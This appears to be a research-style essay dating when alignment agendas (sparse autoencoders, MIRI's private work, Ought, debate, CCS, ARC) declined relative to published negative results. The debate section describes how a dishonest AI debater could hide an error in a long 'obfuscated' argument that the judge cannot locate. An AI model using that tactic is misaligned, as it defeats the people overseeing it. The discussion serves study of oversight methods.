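Defenders of SAEs most often accept the negative results but argue that they apply only to concepts the researcher already has in mind. The position paper on discovering unknown concepts made this argument in mid-2025, and the DeepMind team agreed by December. Nanda said that SAEs were "pretty great" for generating unexpected hypotheses but lost to simple methods when the concept was known in advance.

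The people who left sparse autoencoder research and many of those who stayed agree on much of the evidence. They disagree about how much effort a good tool for exploration deserves, and probing and steering experiments can't resolve that.

Many people had hoped that SAEs would lead to a complete and accurate catalogue of a model's concepts, which could then be used to show that none of them were dangerous. Sam Marks, the lead author of an earlier SAE paper, wrote in the comments on the March post that those people should change their minds a good deal. Marks had less to revise, having always treated SAEs as a fancy way of grouping activations that was only loosely tied to the model's workings.

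### The order for the field

The record up to October 2026 suggests that publications on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) across the field did not fall after the negative results. Many researchers had reasons to continue that the tests did not address, and others were repairing the method or building better tests, so the record does not show that they ignored the evidence. The DeepMind team also made it cheaper to continue, since anyone can now use its SAEs for Gemma 3 without paying to train their own.

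The record also does not show that the field responded well. The counts would not distinguish a researcher who kept steering models with SAEs because everyone else did from one who had read the negative papers and found a way around them. Comparing the tested and untested parts of the agenda could help separate the two. The survey's public register of 138 studies would be a good place to start, once someone has dated each study by its first preprint.

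## Agendas that faded before or without a published negative result

Research on sparse autoencoders continued after several published failures. In other areas of alignment, researchers stopped work when little or nothing had been published about what had gone wrong.

### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), best known for agent foundations, started a separate set of projects in 2017. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described the main one as a search for new foundations for optimisation. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to improve its performance, and the resulting network is hard to understand. MIRI wanted an alternative that would be as widely useful but transparent from the start, and it wrote software to test its ideas.

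In the same post, from 22 November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Soares feared that insights about alignment might also help people build more capable AI, and doubted that half-finished ideas would be much use to outsiders. Researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. Soares expected to lose useful feedback from researchers elsewhere, but thought the benefits outweighed that loss. Soares wrote at the time that "none of us expect this research to die soon."

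The project lasted about two more years. In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. On 21 December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, its leading figures, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether it had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue existing projects and others moved to new experiments.

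MIRI probably left the agenda between March and December 2020. By its own account, it moved many of its researchers to shared houses in rural areas that March, and it credits the new arrangement with faster feedback and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was leaving this agenda.

A count of papers would not have revealed the decline of the projects MIRI began in 2017. MIRI researchers published two substantial theoretical frameworks in 2020, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, so the year looks productive from outside. MIRI warned, however, that its public work was not representative of its work as a whole. MIRI's statement concerned only the 2017 projects, and its work on agent foundations continued.

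The December statement announced failure without giving an experiment or proof, so this is best classed as an exit without a published negative result. Herding would be a misleading explanation here, even though the earlier rough calculation treated a decline with no earlier published negative result as favouring it. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and said that their next directions were unlikely to resemble the popular ones. Lack of money does not explain the exit well either, because MIRI spent about $7.4 million in 2020, more than it had forecast, and skipped its winter fundraiser partly because donors had already given so much.

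Updating on evidence fits better, but some of that evidence concerned the pace of the work, which Soares wrote was too slow given how soon general AI might arrive. A project can fail by that standard even if its central idea is sound, and many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Outsiders can't check any of this. MIRI quoted the same verdict on these years in its next strategy update, in 2024.

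### Ought and factored cognition

Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small pieces, each handled by someone who sees little of the rest. If it works, people could supervise an AI on a task too large for any one of them to check, because each would check only one piece. Ought, a non-profit, tested the idea with human participants.

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical coding problems in relay. Each worked for ten minutes and then handed the notes and code to someone new. They started 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on a problem without correcting a mistake in one line of code. The organisers had not made a rigorous comparison, so they concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in relay than alone.

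In 2019 Ought turned from solving problems to checking arguments. Ought (2020) reported an experiment using Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported each of those with quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges saw one step at a time, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. Ought counted the original claim as true only if every step passed.

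| What the judges evaluated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% |
| The claim with smaller claims, each with quotations | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and separately for each row. Under another reasonable rule, accuracy for the most detailed arguments was 59%, which with 49 arguments is only about 1.3 standard deviations above chance. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought called the method "brittle" in its current form.

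The result is weak evidence about the agenda's central claim, that splitting a problem further lets people handle harder ones. If the claim were true, accuracy should rise as arguments gain more levels. The rise from 65% to 69% is well within the range of chance, and Ought did not claim a difference. The experiment also had faults that a later version could have fixed. For example, the experts could rebut a step only with quotations, so they could not point out that a key piece of evidence was missing.

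The dates are unusually clear:

- **28 October 2019:** Ought reported that more than 60 participants were putting in over 150 hours a week, and that it was building new software for such experiments.
- **End of 2019:** Ought wrapped up the experiments, according to its later announcement of a forecasting tool.
- **11 January 2020:** Ought published the film-review report, which still looked forward to arguments with five levels and to claims about whole collections of books.
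- **17 July 2020:** The relay write-up appeared, according to LessWrong's *Ought* page.

Going by public dates, Ought stopped its experiments a week or two before its report came out. The staff already knew their results by then, so they could have been responding to them, but the announcement that mentions the end of the experiments gives no reason for it. Ought had not run out of money, since it announced $3.8 million in donations soon after the report. One reader later asked on a forum why the promised follow-up had never appeared and what that implied about the whole approach.

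The relay experiment also shows how the nine-month window suggested earlier for most results can miss reactions to private results. Its write-up came about 20 months after the last session, because the organisers had treated the experiment as exploratory and had not prioritised writing it up. If someone heard about the relay in early 2019 and gave up on factored cognition, their decision would fall outside the window even though they were responding to real evidence.

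Ought ended its human experiments but did not give up the idea of factored cognition. In its *AMA*, a public question session in August 2022, staff said that their whole approach still rested on reasoning steps that people could endorse. Their research assistant, Elicit, could split a question such as "Was this a double-blind study?" into smaller questions for language models. Staff also named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in factored cognition. The safest conclusion is that Ought left one experimental programme just before publication, for unknown reasons.

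### Abandoned, or correctly abandoned

Forum users once tried to list the alignment ideas that the field had more or less given up. One asked whether the list was for ideas that had been "correctly abandoned" or for any that people seemed to have stopped pursuing, and the person who had started the discussion said the latter. Another user then added a scheme based on factored cognition.

The replies show that an agenda's disappearance proves little. One user thought that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what a person wants by working alongside them, was basically right, but agreed that researchers had largely abandoned it because it was hard to protect against mistaken assumptions about the person. Another argued that quantilisers, which limit how hard an AI pursues its goal by keeping its choices close to a distribution of behaviour that people already trust,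 had survived by accident. Companies do something similar when they penalise a chatbot for drifting too far from its original model during training, but they adopted the penalty because outputs turned to nonsense without it.

An agenda can also lose its researchers to a related one without anybody deciding to stop. Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which many models that imitate a human work together on problems that none could solve alone, and a new model learns to imitate the group. *What just happened?* describes it as the most discussed of three proposals for scalable oversight around 2018. But its supporters at OpenAI were soon doing engineering that had little to do with it. They worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first with simple behaviour in toy environments and later with language models.

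Researchers who moved from amplification to RLHF kept publishing on alignment, often with the same colleagues. Counting alignment authors would therefore not reveal the move, and searching for negative results would turn up no obvious cause. RLHF quickly produced systems that people could use, while amplification remained largely theoretical. That difference may have been enough to draw researchers to RLHF, whether or not anyone had concluded that amplification would fail.

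### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) has a much clearer public result. Collin Burns and others introduced it in December 2022 as a way to discover what a language model treats as true without giving it labelled answers. The method takes a yes-or-no question and writes two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". A probe reads the model's activations for each version and estimates the probability that the answer is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise:

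loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first part penalises inconsistency, since the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should add up to 1. Without the second part, the probe could satisfy the first by giving every answer a probability of 0.5. The hope was that few properties other than truth would fit this pattern.

In December 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and others proved that the probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and suppose that the probe gives p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The first part of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is 0. The second part is also 0, because the smaller of h and 1 − h is always 0.

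The problem also appeared in practice. When the researchers randomly attached one of two irrelevant words to each question, the probe often learned to detect the word instead of the answer.

This negative result is close to ideal for a timing study because it combines a proof with an experiment and contradicts the reason for expecting the method to work. It also appeared only about a year after the method did, so there was little time for an earlier decline.

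The timing and size of the decline in work on CCS are harder to establish, partly because researchers still pursue its aim with other methods. In its 2025 review, Arb Research lists *Unsupervised Elicitation* by Jiaxin Wen and others, which also looks for answers that are consistent with one another but uses them to train the model itself. A researcher who moved from CCS to this kind of work would have kept the goal and left the method, either because it failed or because something better came along. Whether the decline came before or after the published negative results will remain unclear until someone counts the papers and sorts them by how they use CCS.

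### Debate

In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. The approach depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones.

In December 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano publicly described a theoretical obstacle, the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may be able to give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. Suppose the argument has 100 steps and one is wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but not which step to attack. A judge who checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time.

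The best-known experimental failures came in 2022. Alicia Parrish and others asked people to write arguments for right and wrong answers to hard reading questions, then showed them to judges who had not read the full passage. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate. A second round of counter-arguments, tested in a follow-up paper the same year, did not help either.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, asked whether these failures were inherent to judges who see little context or came from specific choices about how people interacted with the models. The answer determines whether the results count against debate in general. The obfuscated-arguments problem, by contrast, would arise even with a careful judge and a well-designed interface.

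Later work suggests the design mattered a good deal. In 2024 Akbir Khan and others reported that debates between language models helped both people and weaker models answer reading questions. Their debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from the text. Parrish and others had already found that well-chosen excerpts helped judges, so part of the improvement may have come from the quotations rather than the exchange of arguments.

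Research on debate was active again by 2025. Arb Research credits it with six outputs for the year to 30 November and names researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. One output, *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, proposes a new set of rules meant to deal with the theoretical obstacle of obfuscated arguments.

The negative results came first, and no lasting decline followed, though there may have been a temporary one. A study ending in early 2023 could have recorded a decline after two null results in one year, but would have misjudged how long it lasted. It is therefore worth waiting at least two years after a fall before calling it a lasting decline.

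### ARC's heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to turn informal explanations of a neural network's behaviour into mathematical objects that a computer can find and use. Such an explanation might reveal that a network will behave dangerously once in a billion cases, which ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. Arb Research describes the current target as predictions at least as accurate as those from running the network on a sample of inputs.

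David Matolcsi published a critique, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, in 2025, but the work continued. The 2025 review describes an active agenda with a current target and between one and ten full-time researchers.

The review lists five outputs for the agenda that year, including Matolcsi's critique. Excluding the critique leaves four, and a count that small often varies by two from year to year by chance. Even if half the researchers had left the following month, the publication record might not show it. The available evidence is consistent with no visible decline after the negative result, but it could not have revealed a moderate decline.

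### People who leave with nothing to publish

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) offers an explanation for quiet declines using two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly realises that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. On this account, an agenda can decline without herding or a published failure.

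Wentworth thinks most of the field has drifted towards easy problems in this way, and compares it to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The selection does not depend on that judgement, and Wentworth points out that the easy problems could also be the right ones.

This effect could be strong even if nobody publishes a negative result or copies anyone else. Suppose that 40 newcomers join each of two agendas, and anyone who produces nothing tangible in a six-month period leaves. If each person's chance of producing something in that time is 20% on the hard agenda and 70% on the easier one, about two people will remain on the hard agenda after a year and about 20 on the easier one.

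Alice left in response to evidence, but it showed only that she could not make headway in a few months, not that the approach fails. There is no obvious paper to write about that, and her departure would look the same in the records as one caused by fashion.

The dates of many such departures could help show why people left. People who leave because they are making no progress should tend to do so about the same length of time after they arrive, while people reacting to the same news might leave around the same date. Short grants complicate this test because people funded in the same round may all decide whether to continue at the same time.

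Wentworth also suggests that many people flinch from the hardest part of a problem and then find reasons to work on something easier. One sceptic replied that colleagues reward people who identify important new difficulties. If that is true, Alice had a good reason to write up what she had learned, and quiet exits should be rarer than Wentworth supposes. Matolcsi's critique of ARC is one such write-up, though outsiders are unlikely to find critiques that were never published.

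In later reviews posted with Wentworth's essay, two reviewers disagree about its value. One objects that the field is growing, including many kinds of agent foundations work, and that much of what Wentworth criticises is a sensible preference for tractable problems. This reviewer also says Wentworth misjudges the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The other reviewer finds the account insightful but thinks people can do excellent work by following their curiosity without aiming directly at the central problem.

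These objections mostly concern whether the field has chosen the wrong problems. They do less to weaken the narrower claim that people without results leave more often, which would be unsurprising in any field with short grants. But Wentworth supports that claim with invented characters rather than data, so nobody knows how many real departures it explains. Debate also doesn't fit well as an example of an easy agenda, because some of its researchers have stayed to work on obfuscated arguments, one of the hardest objections to it.

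### The documented cases

| Case | Public negative result | What happened to the work | Order that fits | Confidence in the dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 projects | Only a statement of failure, December 2020 | Leaders moved on during 2020 | Exit without a published result | Medium: a nine-month range, from MIRI's own account |
| Ought's human experiments | Mixed report, January 2020; relay, July 2020 | Ended in late 2019 | Exit just before publication | High |
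| Amplification at OpenAI | None identified | Drifted towards RLHF after about 2018 | Decline without a published result | Low |
| Contrast-consistent search | December 2023 | Not measured | Unsettled | High for the result, none for a decline |
| Debate | December 2020 and 2022 | Active in 2025 | Results without a lasting decline | Medium: an earlier dip is possible |
| ARC's heuristic explanations | 2025 | Continued | Result without a visible decline | Low: too few outputs |
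| Sparse autoencoders, DeepMind team | From October 2024 | Mostly stopped by March 2025 | Exit after the results | High |
| Sparse autoencoders, whole field | From 2024 | No clear fall by October 2026 | Results without a clear decline | Medium |

The table can't show how common each order of events is, because it includes only agendas that left some public trace. MIRI and Ought had donors and websites, so they had reasons to explain a change of plan, while two people whose grant runs out usually don't. Published critiques also tend to concern large or well-known agendas, which probably makes survival after a negative result look more common than it is.

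Lists of dead agendas do not fill the gap. The 2025 review has two inactive entries, and neither is a case in the table. Arb Research separately names three organisations, Conjecture, Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs, that were active that year but had no public technical safety output it knew of. MIRI's private projects would have looked much the same in 2019, and someone who treated a lack of public output as inactivity would have dated their end at least a year too early.

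The resulting bias could be large. Suppose 30 agendas declined, six after a published negative result and 24 quietly. If a researcher can document 80% of the first group but only 10% of the second, the study will include about five declines that followed a negative result and two that did not. Roughly two thirds of the documented declines would then follow a published negative result, compared with one fifth of all declines.
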